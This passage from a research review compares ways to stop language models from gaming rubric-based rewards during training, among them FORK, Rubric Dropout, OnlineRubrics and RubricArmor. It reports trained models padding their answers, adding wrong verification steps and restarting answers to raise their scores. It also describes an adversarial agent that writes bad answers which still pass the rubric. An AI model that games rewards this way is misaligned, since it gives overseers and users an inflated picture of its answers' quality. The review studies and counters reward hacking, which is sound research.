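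Neither model depends on the rule for combining criteria. Theorem 1 applies to any proxy that rises with each listed attribute, so adding up the points differently can't protect the unlisted ones. In the experiments of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, though, grouping the same medical criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. A grouped reward gives no credit for meeting one more criterion while the rest of the group is unmet, so it doesn't rise with every listed attribute and the theorem doesn't cover it.

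## Repairs compared on rubric training

The mathematical models suggest that a quality is safe only if the reward names it and gives it enough weight. They don't show how well that works with a real judge and language model. In October 2026, Ryu and colleagues compared several repairs. Like Mahmoud and colleagues, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on RubricHub's medical prompts. They changed only the reward between runs.

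GPT-5.4 then graded the answers. Recall is the weighted share of rubric criteria that an answer meets, and precision is the share of its sentences that are necessary and correct. For the win rate, GPT-5.4 compared each answer with the base model's answer, without seeing the rubric.

| Training reward | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | Wins against base model (%) | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
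| None (base model) | 22.6 | 46.6 | – | 2,432 |
| Standard weighted sum | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1 | 9,195 |
| Sum plus two general criteria | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3 | 8,457 |
| Sum with heavier absence-based criteria | 36.4 | 24.2 | 8.5 | 9,106 |
| Sum with criteria updated during training | 38.7 | 26.8 | 10.6 | 8,736 |
| Overall preference | 27.5 | 47.5 | 65.4 | 3,584 |
| FORK | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0 | 3,533 |

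Every version of the weighted sum led to answers of more than 8,000 characters that rarely beat the base model's. The paper's abstract compares FORK's 68.0% with 10.6%, the figure for updated criteria. The figure for the standard reward was 3.1%. In one sample, a user asks whether allergies cause coughing. The model trained on the standard reward answers, signs off with "Stay well!", and then restarts the answer several times.

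The overall-preference reward replaces the sum with a judge's comparison between each new answer and one from the base model. The judge considers coverage, correctness and necessity, and the new answer scores 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. This restored quality, but the model kept only 4.9 of the 13.1 points of recall that standard training had added. With FORK, the team's own reward, it kept 9.9.

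### Why naming the missing qualities helped so little

The two general criteria, on necessity and correctness, name exactly the qualities that the standard reward had damaged, yet the win rate barely rose.

Part of the reason is probably that each criterion has little weight. According to *Rubric Dropout*, a RubricHub medical rubric has about 30 criteria on average. If a rubric has 32 equally weighted criteria, "every part is necessary" accounts for about 3% of the reward. A padded paragraph that meets two more listed criteria adds about 6%, so padding still increases the total reward.

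The criteria are also all-or-nothing. An answer with one bad sentence gets the same verdict as an answer with forty, so training doesn't reward the model for reducing forty bad sentences to one.

Another run by Ryu and colleagues supports this second explanation. They kept the same two qualities but had the judge assess each sentence separately, then combined the share of good sentences with recall as FORK does. The win rate was 44.0% instead of 4.3%. That run also gave the two qualities much more weight in the total, so it doesn't separate the effect of finer grading from that of weight.

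Giving absence-based criteria more weight did no better, and precision fell slightly. Many of these criteria forbid one particular error, such as recommending a certain drug, and don't penalize padding. The judge also chose the new weights separately for each answer, so two answers to the same prompt could be scored with different weights, which may have added noise.

The model trained with the two general criteria met 34.0% of the absence-based criteria in the test rubrics, compared with 40.4% for the base model and 37.2% for the model trained on the standard reward. A version of FORK that gives recall somewhat more weight met 42.9% and was the only trained model in this comparison to improve on the base model. It also met nearly as many presence-based criteria as the standard model (34.9% against 35.3%).

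### How FORK scores an answer

FORK combines recall with precision, and a judge model does most of the work:

1. The judge splits the answer into units, roughly one per sentence. It discards greetings, headings and transitions.
2. It decides which rubric criteria the answer meets, which gives the usual weighted recall, $R$.
3. For each criterion met, it finds the units responsible. The criterion has one point of credit, which those units share equally. A unit can collect credit from several criteria.
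4. It looks at all the units and their credits, without the rubric, and sets a threshold for this answer. Units at or above the threshold count as necessary, unless they repeat an earlier one.
5. It checks separately whether each unit is factually correct.
6. Precision, $P$, is the share of all units that are both necessary and correct.

The reward is a weighted harmonic mean of the two scores:

$$r=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2P+R}$$

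With $\beta=1$, precision and recall count equally, and a higher $\beta$ gives recall more weight. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs. An answer with perfect recall and a precision of 0.1 would score 0.55 with a simple average but only 0.18 with this formula.

In an invented example, a user asks how to stop a nosebleed. The rubric has four criteria: leaning forward (weight 5), pinching the soft part of the nose for 10 to 15 minutes (5), when to see a doctor (3) and common causes (2). The model's answer has eight units:

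| Unit | Credit | Correct | Counts toward precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sit up and lean forward. | 1 | yes | yes |
| Pinch the soft part of your nose. | 0.5 | yes | yes |
| Keep pinching for 10 to 15 minutes. | 0.5 | yes | yes |
| See a doctor if the bleeding won't stop. | 1 | yes | yes |
| Tilting your head back helps the blood to clot. | 0 | no | no |
| Nosebleeds are very common. | 0 | yes | no |
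| Nosebleeds often look worse than they are. | 0 | yes | no |
| Don't blow your nose for the rest of the day. | 0 | yes | no |

The answer leaves out the causes, so recall is 13/15, or 0.87. If the judge sets the threshold at 0.5, four of the eight units count and precision is 0.50. With $\beta=1$ the reward is 0.63, whereas the standard reward would be 0.87. Adding a correct sentence about causes would raise the FORK reward to 0.71, so the model still gains by covering the list. Deleting the false sentence and the two idle remarks about nosebleeds would raise the FORK reward to 0.83 but leave the standard reward unchanged.

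GPT-5.4 also rated the medical answers from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubric:

| Quality | Base model | Standard reward | FORK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.83 | 5.34 | 5.73 |
| Factual correctness | 4.90 | 3.77 | 4.81 |
| Conciseness | 5.58 | 1.14 | 4.49 |
| Relevance | 5.95 | 4.05 | 5.87 |
| Safety | 5.46 | 4.98 | 6.06 |
| Overall | 4.94 | 3.29 | 5.20 |

FORK's answers are less than half as long as the standard model's but score higher on completeness. Safety improved too, although FORK doesn't reward it directly. Conciseness still fell about a point below the base model's, and the answers are 45% longer than before training. FORK mostly prevented a decline in factual correctness and relevance but did not improve them.

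GPT-5.4 used the test instructions from Mahmoud and colleagues' study. They favor a reward like this because they draw attention to false claims and to long answers with mistakes, and FORK trains against both. Ryu and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with another team's instructions, and FORK won 84.8% of the time on RubricHub prompts and 88.6% on HealthBench.

### Useful advice that no criterion names

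The last sentence in the nosebleed answer is good advice, because blowing your nose an hour later may well restart the bleeding. But no criterion mentions it, so it gets no credit, and under FORK's instructions the judge must treat a unit without credit as "never necessary". Once the false and idle sentences are gone, deleting this one would raise the reward from 0.83 to 0.93.

The standard reward neither raises nor lowers the score for such a sentence, but FORK penalizes it. The risk should be greater with short rubrics, which leave out more. RubricHub's long lists probably cover most of what a medical answer needs, and the high completeness rating suggests that the model did not drop much of value. Nobody has run the same check on a rubric with seven or eight criteria, like those of Gunjal and colleagues.

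Ryu and colleagues tested their necessity judgments by measuring recall, which can't reveal this problem because it counts only listed criteria. They took 723 units from 40 of the base model's answers and removed them one by one, starting with those judged unnecessary. Recall hardly fell until they had removed 40% of the units, but removing the advice about nose-blowing would have looked harmless too.

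Having the judge assess each sentence's necessity directly reduces this blind spot, because the test is whether a concise, well-written answer would have included the sentence. The run that did this had a 44.0% win rate, well below FORK's 68.0%. With the other team's instructions, however, the two were nearly equal, at 84.6% and 84.8% on RubricHub prompts. A developer with sparse rubrics might reasonably prefer the direct version, although the training judge was less reliable at this task and agreed only moderately with a panel of stronger models (a correlation of 0.53).

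FORK also takes more compute than a weighted sum. Each sampled answer needs extra judging to split it into units, match them to criteria, set the threshold and check the facts, and GRPO samples 16 answers per prompt.

### Smaller losses on science questions

The team trained models with three of the rewards on RubricHub's science prompts and also tested them on ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions with its own rubrics. The FORK run used $\beta=1.25$.

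| Training reward | Recall, RubricHub (%) | Wins, RubricHub (%) | Length (characters) | Recall, ResearchQA (%) | Wins, ResearchQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 27.3 | – | 2,673 | 48.3 | – |
| Standard weighted sum | 31.4 | 38.6 | 4,453 | 64.4 | 16.1 |
| Sum plus two general criteria | 31.8 | 42.5 | 4,128 | 62.1 | 26.6 |
| FORK | 30.4 | 61.5 | 3,038 | 58.9 | 67.1 |

On RubricHub's own prompts, the standard model won 38.6% of comparisons, compared with 3.1% in medicine. Its answers grew to 1.7 times their original length, while in medicine they grew to 3.8 times. This fits the ProRubric team's point that passing mentions earn less credit in science.

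Padding still occurred. When asked to calculate the work done by a force around a circle, the standard model correctly found $2\pi$. It then added a verification step that wrongly called the force conservative, which would make the work zero, but kept its original answer.

The smaller gap doesn't carry over to ResearchQA, where the standard model won only 16.1% of comparisons. FORK did much better there, but its recall was 5.5 points lower, a loss of about a third of what standard training had gained. Ryu and colleagues call the two recall levels similar, which seems to understate the difference on this benchmark.

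### Rubric Dropout and the two-judge check

*Rubric Dropout* (August 2026) instead attributes the problem to using the same rubric throughout training. Once the model finds a shortcut that satisfies a criterion, the reward reinforces it at every later step. Generic criteria such as "well-organized" are especially vulnerable because one template can satisfy them on thousands of prompts.

To detect the problem, the team uses two judges. GPT-4o-mini supplies the training reward, and every 20 steps both it and Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the same answers to prompts outside the training data. Claude costs 20 times as much per token, so the team uses it only for these periodic tests. Claude, the stronger judge, may be too strict or too lenient, but a constant bias would shift all its scores in the same direction. It would not explain Claude's scores falling while GPT-4o-mini's rise, which would suggest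 a change in the answers themselves. The team acknowledges that a judge whose errors change along with the model could produce the same pattern.

As Qwen3-8B trained on medical prompts, the score Claude gave it on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench, rose to 31.2% near step 240 and then declined. The score GPT-4o-mini gave it kept climbing to 72%, and the gap between the two judges' scores widened from 29 to 44 points. In training on science prompts, the score Claude gave on ResearchQA had fallen about 22 points from its peak by step 600.

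The remedy removes a random share $f$ of each rubric's criteria at every step, always keeping at least three. With $m_k$ equal to 1 for a criterion that stays and 0 for one that goes, the reward is

$$\tilde r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_k m_kw_kc_k(x,y)}{\sum_k m_kw_k}.$$

The method scores all 16 answers to a prompt on the same subset of criteria, so their scores remain comparable. The subset changes the next time the prompt comes up, so a shortcut that satisfies one criterion raises the score only some of the time, while an answer that is better on many criteria scores well on almost any subset. The method needs no extra judge calls.

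These are Claude's average scores over steps 400 to 600:

| Model and test | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, HealthBench-Hard | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4B, HealthBench-Hard | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7B, HealthBench-Hard | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8B, ResearchQA | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, ResearchQA | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, ResearchQA | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The medical gains may be partly luck. Nearly every setting had a single run, but the team trained the 4B medical model with 50% dropout twice. One run averaged 26.2, while the other averaged 23.1, about the same as with no dropout. The science gains are larger and more consistent. The team tried dropping 60% of the criteria only on the 8B medical model, which then scored lower than it did without dropout, probably because the remaining criteria were too few to represent a good answer.

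Dropout mainly slows the decline. The best checkpoint of the 8B medical model scored 31.2% without dropout and 31.5% with half the criteria dropped. In science, the run without dropout peaked at 67.5%, ten points above the average that dropout later maintained. A developer with a second judge could therefore gain more by stopping at the peak than by using dropout. Dropout is most useful to someone who has to train for a long time, or who can't afford a second judge and doesn't know when the peak comes.

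A variant of dropout removes similarly worded criteria together, so that a near-copy of a dropped criterion can't keep rewarding the same behavior. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout across the six settings. For the 4B medical model, however, the result again depends on the run. The variant scored 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in the later runs but 1.1 points lower in the earlier ones.

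Dropout can't reward a quality that the rubric leaves out. Suppose two nosebleed answers meet exactly the same criteria, but one also recommends tilting the head back. Every $c_k$ is the same for both, so they tie under every subset of the criteria. The paper also shows that, before GRPO rescales the rewards, dropout only adds noise and doesn't change the direction of the average advantage. Dropout can still protect an unlisted quality indirectly, by slowing the spread of templates that happen to damage it. Late in the science training without dropout, for example, every answer ran to the length limit.

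The two-judge check has the same limit. Both judges apply the same written criteria, so disagreement between them reveals careless grading but little about what the criteria omit.

### Adding criteria before and during training

Shan and Shao describe rubric exploitation as overfitting to one fixed rubric. Several teams have tried the more direct response of changing what the rubric contains, either before or during training.

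*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* uses the version that takes the least work, a fixed requirement against off-topic material. The judge scores each answer on this requirement from 0 to 100, averaged over 25 attempts, so a slightly padded answer can score higher than a badly padded one. The two yes-or-no criteria in the medical experiment did not allow for such differences of degree. To write the rest of each checklist, a larger model lists the ways that four small models' answers to the instruction could go wrong. This method can catch the mistakes of untrained models but not habits that develop later in training.

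OnlineRubrics looks for those habits as they appear. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric rewards any mention of limewater turning milky, so an answer that adds an irrelevant fact about solubility still gets full marks. To catch this, the software pairs answers from the current model with answers from an earlier version, eight pairs per prompt. A language model lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new criteria, usually about eight after removing duplicates.

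The team supports the idea with a bound. Let $g_U$ be the direction in which training would push the model if the rubric contained every criterion people care about, and $g_R$ the direction under the actual rubric. Then

$$\lVert g_U-g_R\rVert\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathbb E\,\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\rVert^2}\;\sum_{i\in I}|w_i|,$$

where $I$ is the set of missing criteria and $w_i$ are their true weights. Each genuine criterion that joins the list lowers the limit on the error by an amount proportional to its weight. The bound assumes that the listed criteria are right, have the right weights and get accurate verdicts. It also limits only the worst case, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular addition helps.

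Compared with human-written rubrics alone, OnlineRubrics raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's win rate on Arena-Hard from 52.4% to as much as 56.5%, and its accuracy on hard science questions from 36.2% to as much as 38.1%. It did much worse in Ryu and colleagues' medical table, where it is listed as "criteria updated during training" and won only 10.6% of comparisons. One possible reason is that the new criteria had less influence there. The human rubrics had 10 to 18 criteria on average, so adding eight had a large effect, but eight would be only a fifth of an expanded medical rubric. Comparing a long answer with a short one may also produce criteria that reward the extra content, which would be consistent with the medical run ending with the highest recall in the table.

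In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) update the criteria while training a model that searches the web and writes research reports. The first criteria for most prompts come from a web search on the question, so they can include facts the rubric writer didn't know. At each step, GPT-4.1 reads all the sampled answers to a prompt, then adds positive criteria that reward useful findings missing from the rubric and negative criteria that penalize bad habits, such as copying source text word for word to make citations look accurate.

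To keep the list short, the software deletes any added criterion on which all the answers get the same score, then keeps the remaining ones that separate the answers most. This reduces judging, and the model learns nothing under GRPO from a criterion on which all the answers tie. But the software also deletes criteria that every answer fails. If all the answers are padded, it deletes a new criterion against padding, even though that is when the criterion is most needed.

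Without the evolving criteria, average scores across three benchmarks were up to 2 points lower, and the gap widened as training went on. This is a modest share of the total improvement from reinforcement learning, which raised the average on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. All of these benchmarks are scored with rubrics, so they are weak evidence about unlisted qualities. Scores on short factual questions, which this stage of training did not include, rose from 58.0 to 61.3. The approach doesn't depend on a powerful judge. When Qwen3-8B, the model that DR Tulu started from, wrote the criteria and graded answers against them, the average after 1,000 steps was only 1.3 points lower than with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini.

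The final DR Tulu run took 27,000 GPU hours, though fixed rubrics would have required most of that too. Shan and Shao warn that when the rubric and the model change together, they can reinforce each other's errors, and the criteria can drift away from what people want. A fixed rubric at least stays available for inspection. Under the theorem on revising objectives, each revision also has to come before the model has moved too far.

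*AdvancedIF* avoids drift by adding a fixed set of negative criteria for known failures. *Rubric Dropout* points out that someone has to write these criteria, and they can't cover a failure nobody has seen yet. The results for the two general criteria in medicine suggest that such a set needs a lot of weight to have much effect.

### Attacking the rubric first

Criteria can also come from very good answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that reward hacking happens when a reward can't tell excellent answers from great ones, because training pushes the model toward answers of that quality. They derive criteria from the differences among strong and varied answers, which may come from better models. This should reveal the finer qualities that distinguish top answers, but it requires a supply of strong answers and may miss faults that none of them have.

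*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, RubricArmor, that deliberately searches for those faults. One AI agent writes a bad answer that meets every criterion. For a question about the capital of France, it might correctly name Paris but place the city in Asia. A separate judge confirms, without seeing the rubric, that the fault is real and serious. Another agent then revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewer finds the other criteria intact. The cycle runs up to seven times per prompt and ends early after three rounds without a change.

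The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time on average across nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for the original rubrics and 74.0% for those made by the *Chasing the Tail* method. Most of the improvement depended on having the attacker write out bad answers. When it only described possible faults, accuracy was 71.7%. The number of criteria hardly grew, from 4.4 to 4.7 on one benchmark, so the improvement came mostly from more precise wording. The repair requires several rounds of model calls per prompt, but only once, before training.

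RubricArmor's definition of a successful attack is too narrow because it requires the bad answer to earn full marks. The dangerous answer in the carbon monoxide example scored 0.67, so it would not have counted as an attack, yet it beat the good answer and training would have favored it. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical model likewise lost quality while meeting fewer than half of its presence-based criteria. Searching for bad answers that outscore good ones would come closer to what happens in training.

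Two of these teams trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, which reports win rates against a reference model, both raw and adjusted for answer length. The teams used different prompts and rubrics, so only comparisons within each experiment are meaningful.

| Experiment | Rubric used in training | Raw win rate (%) | Length-adjusted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rezaei and colleagues | None (starting model) | 30.0 | 28.2 |
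| | Human-written | 46.4 | 28.0 |
| | Human-written plus fixed requirement | 44.4 | 30.3 |
| | OnlineRubrics, compared with previous step | 55.0 | 30.4 |
| | OnlineRubrics, compared with starting model | 54.0 | 31.5 |
| Yang and colleagues | None (starting model) | 27.7 | 28.9 |
| | Written directly by a language model | 32.9 | 30.2 |
| | *Chasing the Tail* | 40.0 | 31.9 |
| | RubricArmor | 39.6 | 33.6 |

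Human-written rubrics raised the raw win rate by 16 points but did not raise the length-adjusted rate, which suggests that most of the apparent gain came from longer answers. OnlineRubrics added up to 9 more points to the raw win rate but at most 3.5 to the adjusted rate. The fixed requirement alone produced most of that adjusted gain and needs almost no extra resources. RubricArmor had the largest adjusted gain in its experiment, 4.7 points over the starting model.

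Yang and colleagues also tested their models on HealthBench-Hard, although the training prompts were general conversations. The communication quality score rose from 52.7 to 56.3 with RubricArmor and fell to 51.2 with the *Chasing the Tail* rubrics, while completeness rose with both.
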